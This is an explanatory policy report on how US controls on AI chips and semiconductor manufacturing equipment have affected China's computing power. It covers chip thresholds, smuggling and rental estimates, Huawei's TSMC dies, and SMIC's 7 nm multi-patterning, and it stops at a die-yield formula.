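# How US controls on chipmaking equipment and on AI chips have each affected China's AI progress

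## What the two kinds of control restrict

Since 2019 the United States, with the Netherlands and Japan, has restricted China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them, both of which China needs for advanced artificial intelligence. AI chips are the processors that train and run large models, and the American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. The machines are called semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or SME. Chip controls are US restrictions on selling finished advanced AI chips to China, or on Chinese firms' use of them abroad. Equipment controls are US, Dutch and Japanese restrictions on selling or servicing the machines.

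The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, issues the American rules. Most of them require exporters to apply for a licence, which the Bureau may refuse. Chip controls and equipment controls work at different speeds, though the Bureau has often issued both in a single document and much public argument treats them as one policy. A chip control reduces China's supply of computing power as soon as a shipment stops, while an equipment control reduces it only when a Chinese factory lacks a machine or spare part and so makes fewer or worse chips than it otherwise would have, which may be years later.

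### From the machine to the model

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. Turning wafers into advanced chips takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Deposition tools lay down thin films of material, lithography machines print a pattern on them with light, etching tools cut the pattern out, and other machines inspect the result. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. Finally, the factory cuts the wafer into dies, the small rectangles of silicon that carry the circuits.

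The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and one can cost nearly $400 million. The previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, uses longer-wavelength light and a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Chipmakers can make finer features than a DUV machine was built for by using multi-patterning, which means printing one layer in several exposures. The extra exposures add steps and chances of error, which tend to lower the yield, the share of working dies on a wafer.

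All these machines stand in a fabrication plant, or fab. A new fab costs $10–20 billion by IAPS's estimate, and equipment makes up 70–80% of that. The equipment controls cut the supply chain between the toolmaker and the Chinese fab. They can stop a plant without covering every machine, because the machines are useful only as a set and need their makers' engineers to keep them running. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, describes how this happened to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that the US government cut off in 2018 over alleged theft of trade secrets. The company had just built a $6 billion plant. On the day of the announcement, staff of the American toolmaker Applied Materials "packed up and left". Engineers from two other American firms soon followed. ASML's engineers left too, perhaps because a lithography machine has little value without American deposition,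 etching and inspection tools. Fujian Jinhua halted operations the next year.

An advanced fab makes an AI chip's logic die, the part that does the calculating. In China, the main producer is SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. Chinese companies that design their own chips could also have them made at foreign fabs, above all TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei, the telecoms and chip-design group, had this option until 2020, when the Bureau barred any fab in the world that used American tools from making chips for it. This ban is a chip control because it keeps finished dies out of China, rather than chipmaking machines. The Bureau tightened the rules on using foreign fabs again in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), foreign fabs and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip from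 an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip, and they now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. The main producers are Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. A packaging plant joins the die and memory into the finished AI chip. The Bureau first restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. This control is in the same entry of the US control list as AI chips, but its effect is closer to that of the equipment controls. A firm that buys a finished Nvidia processor gets the memory inside it, so a shortage of HBM sold separately hurts only firms that build their own processors.

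The chip controls apply to finished chips. They originally restricted only shipments to China, so Chinese developers could still rent American chips in data centres elsewhere. The rule that the Bureau filed on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops. Morrison Foerster say that some of the Bureau's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal can be contested.

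The model is the last link in the chain. Developers use computing power to train it and then, every day, to run it for users. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed American systems. The Bureau never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

### How the law reaches a sale

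The simplest form of control applies to specific items, whoever the buyer is. Anyone exporting an item on the Commerce Control List to a listed destination needs a licence. Khan records that in October 2020 the list covered EUV machines but not etching tools or graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, and that officials approved most applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), added advanced AI chips, computers containing them and more chipmaking tools, and set a presumption of denial for most applications. Officials review applications for tools case by case when they are for plants in China whose owners are American or from certain friendly countries.

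Other controls apply to named buyers. The Entity List is the US government's list of firms that need a licence to receive controlled goods. For the important Chinese chip firms on it, the requirement covers everything under US export jurisdiction, including items that other Chinese customers could order freely. Its weakness is that it covers only the firms it names. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to affiliates of listed firms, but suspended the change that November. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

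A seller may also need a licence because of what the buyer will do with the goods. Under the October 2022 rule, an exporter needs one even for an unlisted item, such as an ordinary valve or pump, if it knows the item is going to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. The same clause covers goods for Chinese companies that make chipmaking tools and their components. The equipment controls therefore applied from the start to indigenisation, the replacement of foreign chips, tools or materials with Chinese ones, as well as to the fabs.

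Two further forms of control extend American law beyond American goods. The rule on US persons applies to people and companies, so an American engineer needs a licence to service a Japanese machine in a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, even if the machine contains nothing American. The foreign direct product rule applies to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. When the Bureau put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American firms had to stop supplying it, but TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan. The 2020 version of the rule covered those chips because TSMC used American machines to make them. In December 2024 the Bureau applied the same reasoning to foreign chipmaking tools, including tools that merely contain chips made with American technology.

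The United States prefers its allies to restrict exports under their own laws. Changes to the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the older multilateral regime, need consensus among more than forty states, including Russia, so the United States negotiated directly with the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cover immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China, and would give allies 150 days to bring their rules into line (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*, 2026). The Dutch government has formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026).

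### The main rules in order

| Date | What changed | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government, at American urging, blocks sales of EUV machines to China | Equipment |
| December 2020 | The US puts SMIC on the Entity List | Equipment |
| October 2022 | The US restricts advanced AI chips, tools for advanced fabs and the work of US persons in such fabs | Both |
| July and September 2023 | Japan, then the Netherlands, require licences for further advanced tools | Equipment |
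| October 2023 | The US redraws its chip thresholds to catch chips designed for China, and adds tools and destinations | Both |
| December 2024 | The US restricts HBM and more tools, extends the foreign direct product rule and lists 140 more entities | Equipment and HBM |
| April and August 2025 | The US requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, then approves sales in return for 15% of the proceeds | Chip (tightened, then loosened) |
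| December 2025 and January 2026 | President Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200, and the Bureau moves applications to case-by-case review | Chip (loosened) |
| November 2026 | The US requires licences for data centres that serve Chinese firms on a large scale, and for chip exports to five more countries | Chip |

The October 2022 rule took effect in three steps, covering tools from 7 October, US persons from 12 October and chips from 21 October, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). The December 2024 package covered 24 types of tool and three types of software, by Thompson Hine's count. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes a complete reversal of policy on the H20 within months, and adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security reportedly held back other measures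 against China during tariff talks. The chip controls have therefore loosened as well as tightened, which matters for any estimate that compares one year with another.

The five countries in the latest rule, which took effect on 19 November, are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Four days later the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, describes these events and treats withdrawing the H200 licences as a decision the administration has yet to make. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said at the end of November that Washington would tighten the controls if it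 confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Tao's 2026 article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*.

### What the US government said the controls were for

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave separate reasons for the chip and equipment controls in its October 2022 rule. It wrote that the chip controls would restrict China's access to advanced chips, and its progress in AI and supercomputing, for uses contrary to US security and foreign policy. The uses it named included designing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, military decision-making and surveillance of citizens. It intended the equipment controls to limit China's ability to obtain the means to produce advanced chips for similar uses.

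The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule issued in December 2024, says that "indigenous production is another means to obtain" advanced chips. By this reasoning, the equipment controls keep China from making the chips that the chip controls stop it from buying. The rule also presents tool controls as central to countering China's effort to build an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry. The first aim is met if China is short of chips while the chip controls last. That shortage could still undermine the second aim if it gave Chinese firms the customers and money to build better tools.

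The November 2026 rule extends the reasoning behind the chip controls to remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the licence for data centres as "a logical extension of existing controls", on the grounds that a Chinese company that may not import these chips should not be able to use large numbers of them remotely.

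### Three outcomes and two measures

"China's AI progress" can mean at least three things: the chips that China can make; the computing power that Chinese firms can use, which also includes chips they import, smuggle or rent abroad; and how capable the best Chinese models are and how many people and businesses their developers can serve. A control may change one of these while leaving another almost unchanged.

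The first two differ widely. IAPS expects Chinese production of AI chips in 2026 to be only 1–2% of US companies' production, a ratio of at least fifty to one. Rhodium Group puts the computing power installed in the United States at roughly six or seven times what Chinese firms will have available in 2027. The figures are not strictly comparable, because one measures a year's output and the other an accumulated stock, but much of the difference comes from Chinese use of foreign chips. Quoting only the production ratio would greatly overstate how short of computing power Chinese developers are.

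The controls affect AI models even less directly, because good algorithms, data and engineers can make up for some missing chips. They can also affect the quality of China's models differently from how widely those models are used. The Chinese analysts whom Tao cites expect tighter controls to make it harder to train frontier models, but see room for cheap AI services that run on domestic chips.

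Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak rate of 8-bit operations per second. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion of these a second. The H20, at about 300 trillion, counts as 0.15 H100e. The unit also makes legal thresholds easier to picture. The November 2026 rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations), or about 760 H100e. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips. An H200 counts as exactly one H100e although it has far more memory, and a Chinese chip with a decent peak speed may do much less useful work if its memory is too slow.

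The marginal effect of a control is the difference it makes to one of the three outcomes when everything else, including the other control, is held as stated. Finding it requires comparing what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without that control. The effect depends heavily on the stated conditions. If Chinese firms could buy any Nvidia chip they liked, a missing tool at SMIC would reduce the number of chips China makes but hardly affect the computing power its developers use. If imports, smuggling and rental were all closed off, the same missing tool would directly reduce that computing power.

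*Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2025, argues that restrictions on chip-design software and fab supplies are a bigger obstacle for China than restrictions on chips, because Chinese firms can rent foreign chips or link many weaker ones. Renting does weaken the chip controls, but it also gives developers computing power that doesn't depend on Chinese fabs, so it reduces the marginal effect of the equipment controls on computing power too.

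Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 suggest how strong this dependence could be. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent American computing power through large US cloud companies, the American lead in computing power would be fivefold with weak growth in Chinese chip production and threefold with strong growth. If Washington enforces strict chip controls instead, the lead would be seventeenfold with weak growth and fivefold with strong growth. These are projections, and Chinese production could grow weakly for reasons other than a lack of foreign tools.

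## How chip controls changed the computing power China could get

Around the start of 2026, Chinese firms could use computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million H100 chips, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Only about a sixth of that came from chips American companies had legally sold to Chinese buyers. The rest came from Chinese-designed chips, smuggled chips and data centres abroad. The chip controls therefore reduced legal sales far more than total computing power.

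### Chips designed to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if its total processing performance was at least 4,800 and its links could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Link speed matters most in training, when thousands of chips work on one model and constantly pass results to each other. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a processing performance of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

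The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could make a chip exportable by altering it to fail just one. For China, it sold the A800, an A100 with the same processing speed but links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800, an H100 with its links slowed to the same rate. Developers who bought H800s had to work around the slower links but lost no processing speed, so for a year the rule did little to reduce the computing power that China could legally buy.

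The October 2023 rule dropped the condition on chip-to-chip link speed, so any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence. The rule also covered chips that scored 2,400 or more, and those that scored 1,600 or more if they packed enough performance into each square millimetre of silicon. This density test was meant to stop designers from dividing one powerful chip into several weaker ones. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored about 2,370.

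But the new rule set no limit on memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. To generate text, a chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Although the H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, ChinaTalk describes it as arguably better than an H100 at this work.

The following estimates are ChinaTalk's, which rest on data from the research group Epoch AI.

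| Chip | When China could buy it freely | Units bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various dates | 35,500 | 22,000 |

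The total is about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, so analysts have to guess how many went to China. The AMD figure is probably too high, because it counts each MI308X as about 0.66 H100e, which would have put the chip well over the 2023 limit. The AMD figure makes up less than 5% of the total.

The 2023 rule made legal computing power much more expensive for Chinese firms. Epoch AI estimates that they spent almost $18 billion on the H20, or about $12,000 a chip and $80,000 for the computing power of one H100. Buyers elsewhere were paying roughly $25,000–40,000 for an H100. A Chinese firm that followed the rules therefore got a third to a half as much computing power for its money when training models, though the disadvantage was much smaller when serving users.

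### The H20 ban and the H200 licences

In April 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed, and legal sales stopped. The US government reversed its position that summer, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports and sales did not resume, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). While sales were stopped, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

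In December 2025, President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the US had offered before, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a total processing performance of about 15,800, but Nvidia's newer B200, worth roughly 2.5 H100e, does not. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must also certify that American customers have enough supply, and that sales to China will not delay US orders or take up foundry capacity needed for them.

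One H200 provides as much arithmetic as nearly seven H20s, so large sales would have changed China's position quickly, but they were slow to come. ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its April 2026 count because the orders were still waiting for approval. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter and had stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

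At $25,000–35,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000–95,000 H200s, or around 3% of the stock that ChinaTalk estimated. The $2.4 billion is also a small part of Nvidia's business, since Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the same quarter.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI based its estimate on two calculations, one starting from chips that left legitimate supply chains (diversion) and the other from chips on sale in China (resale). Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

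To estimate diversion, Epoch AI added up the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to roughly 280,000 H100e. It lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the total (with a range of 10% to 80%). The result was about 530,000 H100e.

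Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, but the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million of it reached China. The figure for the second case, Megaspeed, is based on the company importing about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

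The resale calculation multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year each. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which brought the estimate to about 700,000 H100e. The method follows an earlier study by Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Both calculations depend on much of the same journalism, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent counts would be.

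ChinaTalk's median is lower, at 452,000 H100e. The main disagreement is about which chips smugglers carried in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about half were from Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. A single piece of news can also change these estimates a lot, as when ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

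More recent evidence suggests that smuggling continued on a large scale in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, compares Chinese and Taiwanese trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first sent them. The prices are stronger evidence of smuggling. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, which is typical of machines full of AI chips and far above the price of ordinary servers. *No Red Flags* puts their value at $11 billion or more in 2026, though some may have held licensed H200s.

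SemiAnalysis also estimates, partly from private sources, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and a B200 needs about 2 kilowatts, that is between 1.1 million and 1.9 million H100e. This range is above Epoch AI's median, but SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of an additional year.

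Smuggling also depends on what firms can buy legally. The *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in the roughly three months of the H20 ban. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100e, close to average quarterly H20 sales before the ban. Some of those chips would have arrived without the ban, but judging by the quantities, smugglers could replace a large part of the arithmetic capacity that China lost when the H20 became unavailable. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia does not service them.

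### Computing power rented abroad

A company headquartered in China needs a licence to buy advanced chips, even through a foreign subsidiary. Lawyers saw the guidance Washington issued on this in mid-2026 as a clarification of existing rules (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). But until November 2026 a Chinese developer could generally rent chips that a foreign company owned, provided that neither the customer nor the purpose was on a prohibited list.

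ChinaTalk's median estimate for rented computing power is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That makes it the largest source in the overall estimate and the least certain. ChinaTalk started with data centres built for particular Chinese customers, the most important of which is one that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in the Malaysian state of Johor. It then added ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, and multiplied the result to allow for unreported arrangements. The four largest American cloud companies declined to say how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms.

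The delay in sending data over long distances, which ChinaTalk cites, is a weak reason to doubt that Chinese developers can use this capacity for large training runs. In training, the chips exchange data mainly with each other inside the data centre, and the developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and collect results. Bigger obstacles are probably that China restricts moving user data abroad and that the rented chips are scattered over many sites. A million H100e in one place could train a far larger model than the same number spread across dozens of buildings.

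Supply was already tightening before the US government acted. In early November 2026, Nvidia told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their business must come from customers outside China, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million.

The rule that took effect on 19 November goes much further, and Morrison Foerster describe several features that make its threshold of about 760 H100e hard to avoid. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies when an owner starts serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived, even if that owner had no part in the original export. It covers American chips built into foreign-made systems too, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply.

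Small, separate data centres stay below the rule's threshold, and they can run models for users even if they are unsuitable for training the largest ones. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers face "future export restrictions" if they miss the licence deadline of 17 February 2027. This gives operators a strong reason to comply if they want more American chips, but less reason if they already have all they need. The main effect so far has been on expansion. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out (AIAIAI.FYI,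 *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). It expects that Chinese developers may move training back to China and serve users from abroad.

### Dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei also got around the chip controls by obtaining dies made by TSMC, even though the 2020 rule barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's main AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a TSMC logic die inside. The order had come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the US government put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

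US officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei has supplied 600,000 of the 910B, which uses one die, and 650,000 of its successor, the 910C, which uses two. Those chips needed 1.9 million dies in total. SMIC certainly made some of those dies, and Huawei will have lost some TSMC dies in packaging or kept them in stock, but the TSMC dies alone would have been almost enough for every Ascend chip in the estimate.

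Those processors provide about 700,000 H100e, or a quarter of all the computing power available to Chinese firms. Most estimates count them as Chinese production, which makes China's fabs look more productive than they were. But the dies should be attributed mainly to a failure to enforce the chip controls. They also gave Huawei only a one-time stock. The Bureau responded with a presumption against chips from unapproved designers.

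### China's total stock

ChinaTalk's four sources add up as follows.

| Source | Median H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from American companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Computing power rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
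| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Foreign-designed chips therefore provided about two-thirds of the total. After Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier was T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, with about 70,000 H100e. Eight smaller designers together contributed about 133,000.

A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China's models would need for training and everyday use, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e. Even so, ChinaTalk claims to be right only within an order of magnitude. A Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If that refers to 16-bit operations, as Chinese official figures usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. That is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China, which leaves out the rented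 ones.

Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the same world stock of 20 million H100e. The estimates differ mostly because ChinaTalk included more categories of chips. Epoch AI counted Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China had bought openly. In ChinaTalk's figures, those chips come to 1.16 million H100e, or slightly under 6% of the world stock. Adding chips from smaller Chinese designers brings the share to 7%, adding smuggled chips brings it to 9%, and adding rented chips brings it to 14%.

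Epoch AI's figure better indicates how much computing power China would keep if foreign suppliers cut it off completely, although smuggled chips would still work. ChinaTalk's figure is closer to what Chinese developers could use. Both estimates count rented chips but assign them to different owners. Epoch AI counts a chip in an Oracle data centre as Oracle's, whoever is using it.

### What China would have bought without the controls

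Before the controls, Nvidia dominated the Chinese market and earned a large share of its revenue there. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, said in May 2025 that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. China, including Hong Kong, provided 26% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2022. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told investors in late 2023 that China and a few other restricted destinations had consistently made up 20–25% of data-centre revenue.

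These shares allow a rough estimate of what China would have bought without the restrictions. If Nvidia chips make up about 60% of the world stock of 20 million H100e, they total 12 million. If Chinese customers had continued to buy 20–25% of them, they would have owned 2.4–3.0 million H100e of Nvidia chips by the end of 2025. They legally bought about 440,000. On these assumptions, the controls and Beijing's late restriction on the H20 together cut China's legal purchases from Nvidia by more than four-fifths.

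The effect on usable computing power was much smaller, because firms found substitutes. If Nvidia had kept 95% of the market, Chinese firms would have owned 2.5–3.2 million H100e in all. With the roughly one million they rent abroad, they would have had 3.5–4.2 million. The actual total is 2.8 million, which is between a fifth and a third lower.

That calculation probably overstates the effect of the controls, for two reasons. First, it assumes that Chinese spending would have grown as fast as that of American cloud companies, which is doubtful because their growth was enormous. If China's share of Nvidia's sales had halved for ordinary commercial reasons, the total without the controls would have been only 2.3–2.6 million, and there would be no loss. Second, Chinese firms might have rented less computing power abroad if they could have bought the same chips at home.

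The controls reduced the raw count of China's computing power by between nothing and a third, but the loss in useful work was probably larger. H100e overstates what many Chinese chips can do, and it counts a smuggled server the same as one with the manufacturer's support. Chinese firms also paid more for their computing power and had to spread their work across several incompatible kinds of chip.

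The gap probably widened in 2026. At the old share of 20–25%, Chinese customers would have bought $22–27 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the latest quarter, about ten times the $2.4 billion they actually bought. Even half the old share would have been $11–13 billion, about as much in one quarter as the suspicious server trade that Nanos and colleagues found for 2026. Unless rental grew very fast, the substitutes were no longer making up for the lost purchases.

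Nvidia's suppliers were short of capacity, so it could not have met this demand by making more chips. Many of the chips sold to China would have come out of other customers' orders. The controls therefore added to the American lead in computing power by lowering China's supply and raising everyone else's.

### Whether Beijing's import limits make the controls redundant

The Chinese government now restricts some of the same chip purchases that Washington does. Some therefore object that the US chip controls no longer matter much, since China would refuse the chips anyway. Legal imports cannot exceed the lowest of what Washington allows, what Beijing allows and what Chinese firms want to buy. When Beijing's limit is the lowest, loosening the US limit does not increase legal imports.

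In late 2025, Washington permitted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but Beijing discouraged them and few took place. US rules therefore had almost no marginal effect on H20 sales at that point. This does not show that the rules have little effect on sales of better chips. Washington still does not allow sales of Blackwell chips, so Beijing has never had to decide how many to admit. Beijing did admit $2.4 billion of H200s in a single quarter. Those shipments then stopped, and Nvidia has not explained why, so outsiders cannot tell which government's limit, if either, was responsible.

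Beijing's policy also leaves the other routes largely open. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese companies have rented foreign chips on a huge scale. When Washington restricted rentals in November, Beijing objected and promised "necessary measures" (CNA, *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*, 2026). The objection suggests that Beijing's own limits are meant more to protect Chinese chipmakers' sales at home than to make Chinese companies do without American computing power. Since rented computing power makes up more than a third of the total, the November rule could have a large additional effect even if Beijing never approved another H200.

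The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also argues that American sales would add to China's supply of chips rather than replace Chinese ones. This holds if Chinese chipmakers are short of parts and already sell everything they can make. If they are short of customers instead, each imported chip may take a sale from Huawei, and China's total hardly changes. The first case fits 2026 better, because a memory shortage was limiting Huawei's output.

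Beijing's limits on chip imports strengthen the think tank's argument in one respect. Officials who want to protect Huawei can allow foreign chips in when domestic supply runs short and block them when it recovers. Under that policy, Chinese firms would import fewer American chips than they want, but almost every chip they did import would add to the country's computing power.

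## How equipment controls limit the making of logic dies

Huawei has used up most of the dies that TSMC made for it, so SMIC must now make most of the logic dies for China's AI chips. SMIC has never owned an EUV machine, so it makes 7 nm-class dies with older machines. These dies have about half the transistor density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's latest chips, and the yield on large dies is poor. The density gap exists mainly because the Dutch government refused in 2019 to let ASML ship EUV machines to China. The effect of the rules imposed from 2022 on is harder to identify, because Chinese firms kept buying tens of billions of dollars' worth of foreign tools a year.

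### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

Names such as "7 nm" are labels for a generation of chipmaking, and the finest lines on a 7 nm chip are about 20 nanometres wide. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k describes how well the rest of the process performs. The value of k cannot go below 0.25. An immersion machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and has an NA of 1.35, so its limit is about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and has an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nanometres.

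An immersion machine therefore cannot print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip in one exposure, so the fab has to use multi-patterning. The simpler method splits a layer's pattern between two plates, called masks. The fab prints and etches every other line, then prints and etches the rest in the gaps. If the second exposure is a few nanometres out of place, the circuit may fail.

The other method needs only one exposure for the lines. The fab coats the sides of the lines with a thin film and then removes the lines, leaving two narrow walls of film for each original line. Repeating the process gives four. The walls form already aligned with one another, but the fab needs more deposition and etching, and further exposures to cut the walls to length. Multi-patterning therefore makes a fab more dependent on American and Japanese deposition and etching tools as well as on Dutch lithography machines,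 called scanners.

A 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. With immersion machines, a fab must print the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times each, which brings the total to roughly 90–115 exposures. Every extra exposure lowers the yield and takes up machine time, so each machine finishes fewer wafers.

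TSMC had already proven the technique in 2018, when it introduced its first 7 nm process using only immersion machines. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022, and in 2023 it made the processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) describes that phone as Huawei's return to the 5G market after years of tightening controls.

### Why Huawei shrank its dies

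Defects land on a wafer more or less at random. If a wafer has D defects per unit of area and a die has area A, the average die has A × D defects. The chance that a particular die has none, and therefore the yield, is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

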